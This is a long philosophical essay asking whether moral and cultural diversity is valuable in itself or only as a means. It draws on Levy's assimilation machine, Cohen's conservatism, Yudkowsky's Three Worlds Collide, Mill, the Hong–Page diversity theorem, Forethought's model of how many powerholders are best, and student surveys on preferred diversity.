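MacAskill distinguishes types of experience by features such as whether an experience is joyful or peaceful, how complex it is, which senses it involves, what it represents and how long it lasts. He does not list the value system of the person who has it. Suppose we fill in the nine cells for the shared-values world, with its monks, explorers and divers, and it scores 6.38. If the same people led the same lives but ranked the basic goods differently, and their days still felt the same to them, every experience would stay in the same cell and the score would still be 6.38. Livermore's theory gives the same result, because it also measures the variety of experience.

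The scores would differ if people's values changed what they experienced, which seems likely. Prayer may feel different to a monk who thinks that nothing matters more than God, and Livermore says that losing a worldview means losing a way of experiencing the world. Some experiences, such as entering into the very different outlook of a living neighbour, require other people to have different values. A world with mixed values could therefore contain experiences that are missing from a world where everyone agrees.

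But the comparison requires the lives in the two worlds to be equally varied, and in that case they would not be. The mixed-values world would be better because its people had more kinds of experience, and their different values would be a means to that variety. If artists or brain implants could supply the same range of experience to people who agreed about everything, neither theory would count their agreement as a loss.

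The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to drawing such a map. It argues that we can't list and score the possible kinds of good life in advance, because people find out what is worth caring about by living and arguing with one another. On this view, variety is valuable as a result of that process, and a planner who aimed directly at variety would miss what makes it valuable. The essay gives people's values a much larger role than MacAskill does. But as with Crowder's appeal to autonomy, the process might end in agreement, and the essay gives no reason to think that would be bad.

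MacAskill could add values to the map. He leaves open whether to count experiences, whole lives or other things that are good for people, such as getting what they want, and he says that the distances should reflect our considered moral judgements. So we could place the monk's devotion and the explorer's in different cells even if they felt exactly alike. Weitzman's formula works with any distances, including those between value systems. But we would have to decide that differences in values matter for their own sake before we put them on the map, so the higher score of the mixed-values world would not be a reason to believe that they do.

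## When a way of life ends and nobody is harmed

Languages and customs disappear all the time, and people with no connection to them are often sorry. Neil Levy imagines an assimilation machine whose users change willingly and painlessly and may be better off, which removes the usual reasons for being sorry. In his examples, Inuit and Aboriginal Australians use it to become Western, English-speaking liberals. Levy thinks we would still feel that something bad had happened, and Baum and Owe agree.

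Something similar happens without a machine. According to *Identity and Essence* (Broadview Press, 2011), the attractions of the majority's way of life now erode aboriginal cultures more than government policy does. But as the philosopher David Heyd points out in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity* (2010), it is often hard to tell whether a culture is declining by itself or under pressure from outside. Levy avoids this problem by stipulating that everyone is willing.

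### The argument Levy took from the debate about species

The philosopher Elliott Sober asked in 1986 whether a concern for biodiversity could explain why some environmentalists worry so much about every extinction. In a world with many species, losing a few makes little difference to the variety of life. Levy applies the same reasoning to cultures:

1. If we cared only about the diversity of cultures, we would mind losing one only as much as the loss lowered diversity.
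2. Where there are many cultures, losing one hardly lowers diversity.
3. We mind the loss a great deal.
4. So diversity can't be all we care about.

The second premise is usually true. Suppose there are a hundred equally common cultures with nothing in common. The measure that multiplies shares by distances gives them a score of 0.495. If one disappears and the rest remain equally common, that score falls by about 0.01 per cent, while the score on Weitzman's formula falls by about 1 per cent.

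The premise can fail for a culture with no close relatives. Suppose ninety-nine cultures are 0.1 apart from each other and the hundredth is 10 away from all of them. Weitzman's formula gives a diversity of 19.8 with the hundredth and 9.8 without it, so losing that one culture cuts diversity by about half. Levy should therefore choose a culture that closely resembles several survivors. If losing that culture still seems grave, diversity is unlikely to be the reason.

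The third premise needs more care. Colonists mistreated both of the peoples Levy uses as examples, and Heyd thinks guilt about past injustice, more than any ideal of diversity, usually motivates policies to support endangered cultures. To remove the guilt, we could imagine a prosperous sect that nobody ever persecuted, whose last members cheerfully join the majority. Many people would probably still feel some regret, but less. We may also be thinking of one loss as part of a trend. Scientific American describes cultures as falling silent "at a frightening rate", and someone who cares only about diversity could reasonably be alarmed by the first of many small losses.

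Baum and Owe accept Levy's conclusion but point out that diversity can be good for its own sake without being the only thing that is.

A culture also includes much more than a value system. First Things' *McWhorter on the death of languages* reports that the linguist John McWhorter doubts that a worldview dies with each language. He compares languages to whale songs, which differ by chance although whales behave much the same everywhere. He thinks the main loss when a language dies is aesthetic. If he is right, people can mourn a language even when its death has not reduced the diversity of values.

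We could set the machine to change only values. The Inuit would keep their language, songs and hunting, and enjoy them as much as before, but they would weigh loyalty, freedom and truth exactly as the liberals do. Some people would say the culture had survived. Others would say it had lost what mattered most, and their reaction would be better evidence that people care about differences in values.

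### Three reasons to mind

Someone who regrets the end of a way of life may value variety itself, that particular way of life for what it is like, or whatever good things already exist. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the third attitude in a late essay, *Rescuing Conservatism*. He thought we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. He argued that a person who would swap any good thing for a better one cares about the amount of value in the world and not about the things that have it. Cohen didn't think this reason always outweighs others, and he didn't extend it to bad things such as injustice.

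We can tell the three attitudes apart by asking what would make up for the loss.

| What someone values | Would a new and equally unusual culture make up for it? | Would rebuilding the old way of life a century later? | If it had never existed, would there be a reason to start it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety as such | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This way of life, for what it is like | No | Yes | Yes |
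| What already exists | No | No | No |

People often have more than one of these attitudes. The Scientific American article calls each culture "a unique answer to the question of what it means to be human", which is a reason to value each one for itself. It also says that together they form a repertoire for meeting future challenges, which is a reason to want many of them. Baum and Owe report a similar split in a 2013 article by Joachim Boldt on synthetic organisms. Boldt argued that awe at the variety of life is a reason to protect existing species but not to engineer new ones, whereas a sense of kinship among living things could be a reason to do either.

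Members may also love a culture because it is theirs, which Cohen distinguished from valuing a thing because it exists. Matthes, in *Jeffers, Chike. The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, summarises Jeffers's defence of people who keep up a culture so that their group will continue to exist. Jeffers thinks this is permissible, even praiseworthy, and can be a duty when it is part of resisting colonialism or racism. But people who have willingly gone through the machine no longer want their group to continue, so any regret has to come from somebody else.

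### Cultures that serve their members, and cultures that serve everyone

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, values a culture because it gives its members what he calls a context of choice, a range of options that they understand and can build a life from. Courtois (2008), in *A Liberal Defence of the Intrinsic Value of Cultures*, objects that this makes culture merely a means, and argues that liberals should regard cultures as intrinsically valuable. But he thinks a culture has this value only while it contributes to its members' wellbeing and autonomy. If they stop caring about it and let it decay, he sees no further reason to protect it.

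The two philosophers would therefore have trouble explaining what goes wrong in Levy's case. Moving from one culture to another is normally slow and difficult, which is a good reason to protect minorities from having to do it. The machine makes the move painless, and its users go straight from one working context of choice to another. Raz, who also values cultures for the sake of their members, saw no reason to preserve one that could no longer serve them.

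Heyd shows how quickly members' interests can change. Jews who emigrated from eastern Europe to America had an interest in Yiddish newspapers, but their children grew up reading English and didn't miss them. If the papers had survived, the children might have wanted them. The children's interests depended on the culture they grew up in, so we can't use those interests to decide which culture they should have grown up in.

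The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, author of *Rethinking Multiculturalism* (2000), would look for the loss among people who never used the machine. He argues that no culture can express every human capacity and value, so each neglects some that others develop. A neighbouring culture lets us see our own from outside and makes us less dogmatic, even if we could never join it. Rainer Bauböck read Parekh as implying that cultural diversity has intrinsic value. Baum and Owe reply that a wider range of perspectives and better conversation between cultures both benefit people, so the value is instrumental. That seems right. If the majority had lost a useful source of criticism, Levy's case would have victims after all.

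Sober's reasoning also applies to Parekh's account. With a hundred cultures to learn from, we would lose very little if one disappeared, especially one that had left good books. So the chance to learn from other cultures can't explain why losing one seems so grave, and neither can diversity itself.

### How far cultures are like species

Levy's argument began with extinction, and many people think cultures and species deserve protection for the same reasons. The United Nations' 2001 declaration on cultural diversity calls it "as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature". Heyd thinks the comparison is mostly misleading. Awe at a process far older than humanity may be a reason to leave species alone, but it doesn't apply to cultures, which people made and may abandon. And if we protect cultures out of respect for what people achieved, we need a different reason to protect species,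 because nobody was trying to achieve anything when they evolved.

He finds that species and cultures also differ in who has an interest in their survival. Conservationists care about pandas as a species, and few defend an individual panda's right to its traditional way of life. Claims on behalf of a culture usually rest on its members' interests. Those members can change their minds, as Levy's volunteers do, whereas a species has no wishes.

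These differences don't refute Levy, who needs only the point that one loss among many can seem grave while hardly affecting diversity. They matter when we ask what else we care about, because the answer may differ between species and cultures. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 43 Summary* lists several reasons for valuing species that Sober found inadequate, including that an obscure species might prove useful. Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, thinks Sober dismissed this reason too quickly, since it concerns probabilities and not mere ignorance. Sober settled on aesthetic value. As Heyd explains, he thought species resemble works of art because they are unique, gain value from being rare, and belong in their original setting. This view fits an attachment to particular things better than a love of variety, since a lover of Vermeer would not accept a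 good new painting in exchange for a lost Vermeer.

Heyd raises a difficulty for anyone who values things because they exist. By one estimate, 99.9 per cent of all species have died out, and we don't grieve for the dinosaurs. Cohen could answer that his principle is to keep good things that still exist. But we are more selective than this principle suggests. Heyd notes that hardly anyone would feel ashamed to see a species of rat or bacterium disappear. He also distinguishes keeping a way of life going from the "archival motive", the wish to have a record of whatever once existed. A museum can satisfy that wish, but the way of life it records has usually ended.

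### The Superhappies' offer

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) describes a change that would affect all of humanity. A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and regard this as the core of morality. The Superhappies have abolished their own pain, and they are as appalled by humans, who let their children suffer, as humans are by the Babyeaters. The Superhappies are also much more powerful than the other two species.

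The Superhappies propose to "combine and compromise the utility functions of the three species", in a passage quoted in *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* on the storytelling wiki All The Tropes. A utility function ranks outcomes by how much someone wants them. The Babyeaters would eat their young before the young became conscious, and humans would give up pain. In return, the Superhappies would learn to enjoy art and humour, and they and the humans would start eating their own unconscious young so that the Babyeaters would find them more admirable.

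This counts as a compromise because the strongest party changes too, although it could have imposed its own values. But the Babyeaters reject the offer, and the Superhappies intend to change them anyway. Some readers also thought that humans would get very little in return for giving up part of their nature, since nobody on the ship had longed for aliens to tell jokes.

The plan would keep some of what each species values, and all three might end up valuing more things than before. It would also make their value systems nearly the same. If the Superhappies did this with every species they met, each meeting would leave fewer value systems, even if each merged system was richer than the ones it replaced.

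In Yudkowsky's "Normal Ending", humanity accepts the deal and is no longer able to suffer. In the "True Ending", the Ship's Confessor, who watches over the crew's sanity, stuns the captain before he can go through with it. The crew then blow up the star Huygens to cut the only route to Earth. The fifteen billion people who live around Huygens have less than four hours to escape. Just before the explosion, the pilot sends humanity a last message: "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

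### Why refuse, and why so many readers would have accepted

All The Tropes takes Yudkowsky to favour the True Ending, but reports that many readers preferred the other ending. It suggests that the story undermines its own point. The pilot seems to fear wireheading, a life of nothing but pleasure from direct brain stimulation. But the Superhappies have friends, create things, and came to the star out of the same curiosity as the humans. Someone who would rather be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied pig might still prefer to be a satisfied Archimedes. A reader could also dislike the Superhappies' plan and still think it better than killing billions of people to prevent it.

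One reader attributed the wish to stay human partly to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. The reader argued that people change enormously between five and twenty-five, and that few regret it. But most of us welcome the changes of growing up by the standards we hold at the time, whereas the Superhappies' plan includes some changes that humans would find repellent until they took effect.

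A wish for diversity for its own sake doesn't explain the refusal well. Refusing does leave more value systems in existence, because humans keep theirs while the Superhappies merge with the Babyeaters. But the crew want the Babyeaters to stop eating conscious children, and by destroying Huygens they leave the Superhappies free to change the Babyeaters. Someone who valued diversity might also accept this, because saving the children matters more. A better test is to suppose that, in exchange for changing humanity, the Superhappies had offered to create another species with values as far from their own as human values are. The total diversity would be about the same, but it is hard to imagine the pilot agreeing.

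The pilot's message suggests he is attached to a particular way of life, one that includes sorrow. To find out whether he values it for what it is like or because it already exists, we could ask whether he would want to introduce pain if humans had never felt it. If he thinks a life with some unhappiness is deeper or more honest, he should say yes. If he would defend pain only where people already feel it, he is closer to Cohen, though Cohen's principle would protect only the good parts of human life. One reader proposed that the Superhappies turn pain off by default but let anyone turn it back on. This would satisfy people who want the option, but probably not someone who thinks everyone's life should include a little sorrow.

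Much of the refusal may not depend on any special attachment to variety. Someone who values courage in the face of suffering can foresee that their altered self would not value it, and that less courage would exist as a result. This gives them a reason to resist the change. A species whose members all shared one value system would have the same reason, so it could refuse the Superhappies just as firmly.

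Unlike Levy's machine, the Superhappies also force humanity to choose. Anyone who would refuse the Superhappies but sees nothing wrong with the machine is probably objecting to coercion. Anyone who thinks both are bad must value something that is lost even when everybody is willing, and in both cases "a particular way of life" describes that loss better than "diversity" does.

### Whether new cultures would be enough

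Suppose successors let every existing human culture end painlessly and invent ten thousand new ones, more varied than any in history. People who value diversity as such should welcome this. Others would think something irreplaceable had been lost, even if they admired the new cultures. *The Great Smoothing Out*, an online essay about disappearing traditions, mentions that the Japanese government pays some people to continue culturally important practices. If the aim were only variety, the government could pay them to invent new practices instead.

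The pilot would not be satisfied with the new cultures either, unless some of them kept the place that sorrow has in human life. If they did, and if that was all he cared about, it shouldn't matter to him that other people had designed them. Someone who shares Cohen's attitude would want the old cultures themselves to continue. This person could also welcome new cultures, and would have the same reason to keep a good one once it existed. If successors replaced all ten thousand cultures every century with others just as varied, diversity would never fall, but this person would regret ten thousand losses each time.

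Cohen's attitude can also favour uniformity. If everyone in a world already shared one good value system, someone with this attitude would have a reason to leave that system alone. This may be part of why most of us would hesitate to give half of those people different values. Humans today hold many value systems, so the same attitude gives a reason to want the good ones to last. But it gives no reason to hope that the people of a planet that doesn't exist yet will hold many value systems rather than share one.

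## Diversity of values as a means to other goods

If the people of a new planet hold many value systems, they might discover more and correct more of their mistakes. Someone who doubts that moral diversity is good for its own sake can still defend it for reasons like these. John Stuart Mill gives many such reasons in *On Liberty* (1859), although he thought individuality was part of a good life as well as a means to one.

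### What Mill thought diversity was for

Mill argues that a dissenting opinion may be true, and that even if it is false, arguing with it stops people from holding the truth without understanding the reasons for it. He thinks each side usually has part of the truth. For example, Mill thinks educated Europeans of the eighteenth century, who admired their own civilisation, were nearer the truth than Rousseau, who attacked it. But Rousseau saw the worth of a simple life, which they had overlooked.

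Mill extends this reasoning from opinions to ways of living. People don't yet know the best ways to live, so they should be free to try "different experiments of living" as long as they don't harm others. Everyone else can then copy what works. He credits Europe's progress to the many paths its people and nations took, each of which led to something valuable.

Mill also limits these arguments. He writes that diversity is good "until mankind are much more capable than at present" of seeing every side of a question. He thinks politics needs both a party of order and a party of progress, but only until one party learns to care about both. That party would have a single value system containing several goods.

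Mill's case for individuality has no such time limit. He complains that people hardly recognise spontaneity as having "any intrinsic worth". He thinks it would be a loss to exchange people for machines in human form, even if the machines could build houses, try cases and say prayers, because what people are like matters as well as what they get done. He also holds that a person has no more character than a steam engine if their desires are not their own.

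This is a reason for people to have their own values, but not for those values to differ from other people's. A thousand people could each think hard about how to live and arrive at the same ranking of goods. Mill would have found this unlikely, since he thought people's minds differ at least as much as their feet, and that a way of life that helps one person grow can crush another. But those differences are a reason for people to live in different ways, which they can do while holding the same values.

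Mill seems to value diversity for its own sake when he says the public should welcome differences between people "even though not for the better". But he may have meant only that a bad experiment helps keep people free to try good ones. Earlier in the same chapter, he argues that in an age of conformity the mere refusal to follow custom is a service because it weakens the tyranny of opinion.

### Moral specialists and moral explorers

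The draft by Bailey and Nguyen that prompted Schwitzgebel's essay develops the idea of a division of moral labour. *Outline of "Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor"* (Nguyen and Bailey, 2025) considers people who disagree about the goal, rather than the ordinary case in which people agree on a goal and share out the work. For example, when a student plagiarises, one teacher wants punishment and another wants a conversation and a second chance, and it may be better to have both kinds of teacher. Nguyen, who wrote the outline, warns that it surveys possible arguments and doesn't contain a conclusive one.

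One argument for diversity of values is that temperament affects what people notice. People who are quick to anger at injustice tend to overlook reasons for sympathy, and very sympathetic people tend to overlook reasons for anger. If both temperaments are worth having but are hard to combine in one person, a community needs some people of each kind.

An opponent could reply that a good person would switch between the two as the situation required. Nguyen and Bailey answer that people get better at what they specialise in, and that others can rely on specialists. One of Nguyen's graduate school advisers adapted comments to the student's mood, and the other listed everything wrong with the paper. A student who knows this can go to the first adviser on a bad day and to the second when the paper has to be right.

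As with Raz's monk and explorer, it isn't clear that the two teachers need different value systems. They might agree on how much fairness and mercy matter and still notice different things first. Nguyen and Bailey allow for this possibility, but they also make a bolder claim, that some virtues consist in excluding others. They suggest that the ideal doctor never thinks of doing harm for the greater good. Patients probably are safer with such a doctor. But people who shared a value system could see this too and train some among them to be such doctors, deliberately creating a little moral diversity for the sake of their common values.

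The argument from exploration comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argued that if every scientist worked on the theory with the most evidence behind it, nobody would pursue the less likely ones. Nguyen and Bailey think the same is true of moral outlooks. Gaus's *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (2018) similarly treats moral diversity as a resource that free societies use to discover better ways of living. *Moral Experiments* (Popper and Hänni, 2023) argues that people should make choices likely to teach them something about morality, even if those choices are more likely to be wrong. It also argues for punishing wrongs less harshly in areas where they yield information.

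But Kitcher's scientists all want the truth, and a research council could pay some of them to work on approaches that are less likely to succeed. The case for real differences in values is stronger if people search harder for things they believe in. Mill thought one-sided people were usually the most energetic champions of a neglected truth. Nguyen and Bailey make a similar point by comparison with opposing lawyers, who may explore a case more fully because each is committed to one side.

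### Hedging when nobody knows what is good

Moral diversity can also work as insurance. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that one thing is what matters and a 30 per cent chance that another is. If everyone pursues the first, the future has a 70 per cent chance of being perfect and a 30 per cent chance of being worthless. If 70 per cent of people pursue the first and 30 per cent the second, the future is certain to contain some of what matters.

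Splitting effort may still give a worse result on average. If a future's value equals the share of effort that goes to the right goal, putting all effort into the most probable goal averages 0.70 and the split averages only 0.58. The split does better if the first efforts towards a goal achieve more than later ones. If value is the square root of the share, for example, the split averages 0.75, while the single goal still averages 0.70.

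So the case for hedging depends partly on whether what matters has diminishing returns. Hedging also doesn't require people to have different values, since people who all accepted the same odds could agree to devote 30 per cent of their effort to the less likely candidate. Mixed values help when people are overconfident. If most people feel certain of the first candidate, they will see no need to hedge, but a minority who feel just as certain of the second will pursue it anyway.

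### Whether diverse groups solve problems better

Lu Hong and Scott Page reported in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a random team from a diverse pool can beat a team of the pool's best performers. For example, suppose a bridge design can be poor, fair or excellent, scoring 1, 2 or 4. Ann can turn a poor design into a fair one but can't improve a fair one. Ben can turn a fair design into an excellent one but can't improve a poor one. If they are equally likely to start with each design, Ann's results average 2.67 and Ben's average 3, so Ben is the better engineer. But Ben and nine copies of him will never improve a poor design, whereas Ann and Ben together always end up with an excellent one.

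Page explains in *Making the Difference* that gains like this come from combining tools, not from spreading risk. If the argument works, it therefore adds something to the case for hedging.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that Hong and Page's theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. Hong and Page assume that no solver always succeeds alone, that whenever one gets stuck another can make progress, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. These assumptions almost immediately imply that a group containing every kind of solver will beat any number of copies of the best one. Thompson also gives a counterexample to the original theorem, which fails if two solutions can have the same score. She adds that people are not copies of one another, since ten people painting a house would probably divide up the walls, while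 ten copies of an algorithm would all paint the same one.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten search procedures picked at random from a pool of 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result. But when she chose groups of ten whose members were as different from one another as possible, they did worse than the median random group. She concludes that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

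*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, rejects her mathematical criticisms but accepts that randomisation is important to the result. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* describes a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models don't reliably show when. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more when a group is estimating a quantity, and ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* notes that empirical studies have found both positive and negative effects of diversity.

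Thompson's point about copies is weaker if successors really are exact copies of one mind, although even they could agree to search in different places. The case for diversity of values has a more basic problem, because all of Hong and Page's problem solvers are trying to maximise the same thing, just as Ann and Ben agree on which bridge is best. If Ann cared only about cost and Ben only about beauty, he might make her cheap bridge beautiful and expensive, and she might change it back. So even if the theorem were sound, it would support using different methods to pursue shared values. Different values could still help indirectly, since people who care about different things often learn different methods.

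### How many people should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) tries to quantify some of these benefits. It starts from the worry that very advanced AI could leave a few people in control of the future. Forethought estimates that the best number of these "powerholders" is between 10,000 and 1,000,000, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do.

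Part of the estimate concerns rare people whom Forethought calls bodhisattvas. They have the correct values, which Forethought assumes here means wanting to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse kinds of flourishing beings. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. Everyone else cares mainly about the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, so bodhisattvas and rivals can easily acquire the distant galaxies and divide them up. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal resources, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its potential value.

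Let *p* be the proportion of bodhisattvas in the population and *q* the proportion of rivals. With enough powerholders, the expected value is *p*/(*p* + *q*). With fewer, there may be nobody of either kind, and then the distant galaxies go to waste. For *N* powerholders drawn at random, the expected value is therefore

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*]

where the part in square brackets is the chance of getting at least one bodhisattva or rival.

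Forethought also considers destroyers, who would ruin everything if they could, for instance by setting off a disaster that spread across the universe. If one destroyer is enough to do this, we must multiply the result by the chance that there are none. The table uses Forethought's example of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people, and the last column adds one destroyer per million.

| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
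| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 43.2% | 42.8% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0% | 18.4% |

With these figures, the best number of people is about 27,000. A smaller group might not include a bodhisattva, and a larger one would be too likely to include a destroyer. Without destroyers, going from 100,000 people to a million makes the result less variable but doesn't raise the average.

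Nobody knows the true proportions. Forethought multiplies several guesses together to estimate that anywhere from one in four people to one in a million are bodhisattvas. It guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million are destroyers. Averaging over that range, it finds that adding powerholders stops helping at about 10,000. But Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, so it gives destroyers less weight than the benefits of diversity.

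The number of powerholders also affects whether they can fund moral public goods, which nobody would pay for alone. In the simplest version, a person gets 1 from each unit they spend on a private project and *m* from each unit that anyone spends on the public good. If all *N* people contribute one unit, each gives up 1 and gains *mN*, so contributing together is worthwhile only if *N* is at least 1/*m*. If *m* is 0.001, it takes a thousand people. Forethought guesses that *m* could be anywhere from 1 down to one in a million, so its estimate extends to a million powerholders.

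This reason mostly favours having many people, whatever their values. A thousand people who all ranked copies of themselves first would face the same problem and could make the same deal. Differences in values do affect which deal people make, as a variant of one of Forethought's examples shows. Ten people each value copies of themselves at 1, the glory of their nation at 0.8, and matter full of pleasure at 0.11. If they come from ten different nations, their best deal is to all fund the pleasure, which gives each of them 1.1. If two come from each of five nations, each pair can get 1.6 by funding its own nation's glory. The group with fewer shared loyalties has more reason to choose something everybody values.

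Powerholders might also reflect better together. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers, and Forethought expects most of the improvement to come from having tens or hundreds of people who can argue as equals. A rare value system might contain an insight that others would accept if a powerful person championed it. But some powerholders might tell their AI systems to find the best version of every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 powerholders would do this, and a single one could make it unnecessary for rare value systems to have powerful champions.

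The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. A small group that seized power together would probably have similar backgrounds, so ten officials from one government might add little more diversity than one. Seizing power is also unfair, and the people who manage it may be worse than average. The model treats the value of the future as proportional to the resources devoted to the right goal, and diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity. Forethought mentions conflict and coordination failures as costs but models only lone destroyers. Forethought's best guess is that the ideal amount of diversity is above the model's range.

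The model also gives no value to diversity among powerholders for its own sake. If everyone were a bodhisattva, one powerholder would be enough for the future to achieve all of its potential value. The universe would be full of diverse beings, but adding a powerholder with different values could only make things worse. Diversity among powerholders helps in this model because nobody knows in advance which people have the right values.

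### If inquiry were finished

We can test these reasons by supposing that people have finished working out what is good, can no longer be wrong about it, and have no conflicts. They would not need dissenters to correct them, experiments to show them how to live, a minority to hedge against their mistakes, or champions for neglected insights. These reasons would then not count against everyone being a bodhisattva.

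Mill considered a similar case, asking whether some people must persist in error so that others can grasp the truth, and answered that they need not. He expected people to dispute fewer doctrines as they improved, and he thought this was mostly good. But people who never have to defend a belief tend to lose a lively understanding of it. Mill therefore wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, something like Socratic questioning or the disputations of medieval universities. People who all shared the same values could do this by taking turns arguing for values that none of them held.

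The argument that diversity promotes peace is also weak. *Moral Diversity Fosters Cultural Looseness and Reduces Norm Policing* (2026) argues that morally diverse communities may be more tolerant of unusual behaviour and less inclined to enforce norms. That might make them more peaceful, although Forethought expects moral diversity to make conflict more likely. People who have no conflicts also don't need diversity to teach them tolerance.

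The division of moral labour might still give successors a reason to preserve diverse values. Nguyen and Bailey distinguish three views of it. Moral diversity might be something we should accept for now but try to overcome, the best arrangement for people with limited minds, or the ideal for any beings even minimally like us. The first view gives no reason to keep diversity once inquiry is finished, and the second gives none to successors with enough time and attention to master every specialism, but the third might still apply. A moral warrior would have little to do in a world without injustice, but Nguyen and Bailey also think that nobody can be both fully serious and fully playful, and that it is good to have some people of each kind. If morally serious people give less weight to fun, a world with both kinds would have some diversity of values and be better for it. Even then, we would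 want that diversity for the sake of the two kinds of character.

Individuality, in the sense of people's values being their own, would also matter just as much after inquiry was finished. But people could all have reached the same values by their own reasoning.

Schwitzgebel thinks moral diversity would still be worth having without any of these benefits, and the test can't show he is wrong. In practice, it may be a very long time before accepting his view rather than the instrumental view would lead anyone to act differently. Mill thought the point where diversity of opinion stops being useful was "at an incalculable distance", and people who all agree may feel they have reached it when they have only stopped looking. Someone who values moral diversity only as a means therefore has a reason to keep dissenters around long after everyone else feels sure.

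## What people say and choose when asked about moral diversity

Schwitzgebel expects most readers to agree that a mixture of values is worth having even when it has no other benefit. We can't test this prediction with philosophers' own intuitions or the split among readers of *Three Worlds Collide*. Psychologists and pollsters have asked many thousands of people about diversity, but usually about race, religion or nationality, and usually about whether it is useful. In the most relevant research, students wanted less variety in moral views than in social background, but still wanted a fair amount of moral variety.

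### How much disagreement students wanted

Haidt, Rosenberg and Hom (2003), in *Differentiating diversities*, asked students at the University of Virginia how much diversity they wanted around them. The first sample was 32 members of an all-male fraternity, nearly everyone in it, and the second was 39 students who belonged to no fraternity or sorority. For each of 16 or 17 features, from ethnicity to views on gun control, students chose a number from 0 (everyone would be the same as them) to 9 (most people would be unlike them and spread over all the possible categories). They answered for the whole university, a seminar of ten people and a roommate. This table averages their answers over three sets of features.

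| Features | Students | University | Seminar | Roommate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class, ethnicity, religion | Fraternity | 6.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| | Others | 6.7 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Views on abortion, guns, the environment, affirmative action | Fraternity | 4.8 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| | Others | 4.7 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Attitudes to alcohol, marijuana and promiscuity | Fraternity | 4.2 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| | Others | 4.3 | 5.0 | 2.4 |

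In every setting, students wanted less variety in moral and political views than in class, ethnicity and religion. Still, a student who wanted everyone at their university to share their view of abortion would have answered 0, and both samples averaged more than 5. This counts against the idea that people simply want everyone else to think as they do, but not strongly, because a student with no clear preference might also pick a number near the middle.

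Students wanted nearly every kind of diversity most in the seminar, although Haidt and colleagues had predicted they would want it most in the university at large, where it would affect them least. Among students outside fraternities, the score for diversity of views on gun control rose from 4.5 for the university to 5.5 for the seminar, while the score for ethnic diversity rose only from 6.8 to 7.1. This looks like an instrumental preference, because disagreement about guns makes for a better class discussion. A student who valued a mixture of values for its own sake would have no special reason to want it in one classroom.

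The low scores for roommates may have an instrumental reason too, since people who share a room have to get along. Haidt and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Jehn, Northcraft and Neale, in which teams whose members disagreed about the team's goals were less effective and had lower morale. Someone could value moral diversity for its own sake and still not want a roommate they would argue with.

### Opinions, religions and values

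These questions measured opinions more than value systems. Two people who care equally about children's safety can disagree about gun control because they disagree about whether the laws work. Religion comes closer to a value system, but Haidt and colleagues counted it as demographic because people are born into one. Both samples wanted a lot of religious variety, about 7 out of 9 in a seminar. If we counted religion as moral instead, the contrast between moral and demographic diversity would shrink.

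However, students may have been thinking of religion as a background rather than a set of convictions. The fraternity members also rated 43 imaginary candidates on a scale from −1 (everybody would be less likely to admit the person) to +1 (everybody would be more likely to). A born-again Christian who tries to convert people scored −0.97, and an Orthodox Jew who wears a yarmulke in public scored −0.69.

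Conservative members of the fraternity tended to favour conservative candidates, and liberal members liberal ones, but these preferences nearly cancelled out. Across all members, a very conservative candidate scored 0.06 and a very liberal one −0.09, so the fraternity as a whole seemed not to care about a candidate's politics. A group can therefore stay politically mixed even if each member prefers his own side, and we can't infer that a society's members want diversity just because the society is diverse.

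The third study avoided the word "diversity". It asked 248 psychology students how facts about a stranger would affect their interest in working with that person on a course or going on a date with them. For a study partner, differences in race, religion and class had almost no effect on average, but students were more reluctant to work with someone who opposed their views on abortion, gay rights or politics. For a date, race and religion mattered as well. Among White students, 58 per cent said they would be more reluctant to date a Black person, which at least suggests that they weren't just giving socially acceptable answers.

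This is consistent with older research. In a 1960 study by Milton Rokeach and colleagues, White participants, some of them in the segregated South, said they would rather be friends with a Black person who shared their beliefs than with a White person who didn't. Rokeach and Mezei observed behaviour in a 1966 experiment. When participants chose people to join for coffee after a group discussion, they picked someone of another race who shared their beliefs more often than someone of their own race who didn't. But these studies all concern the company people want to keep, and someone who avoids people with different beliefs may still be glad that such people exist.

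### Moral conviction and distance

People are especially likely to want agreement about matters they regard as right or wrong. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research finding that people perceive their attitudes on such matters as true for everyone, and that authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on these attitudes. Other strong attitudes need not be like this, since someone may love opera intensely without thinking that everyone else should.

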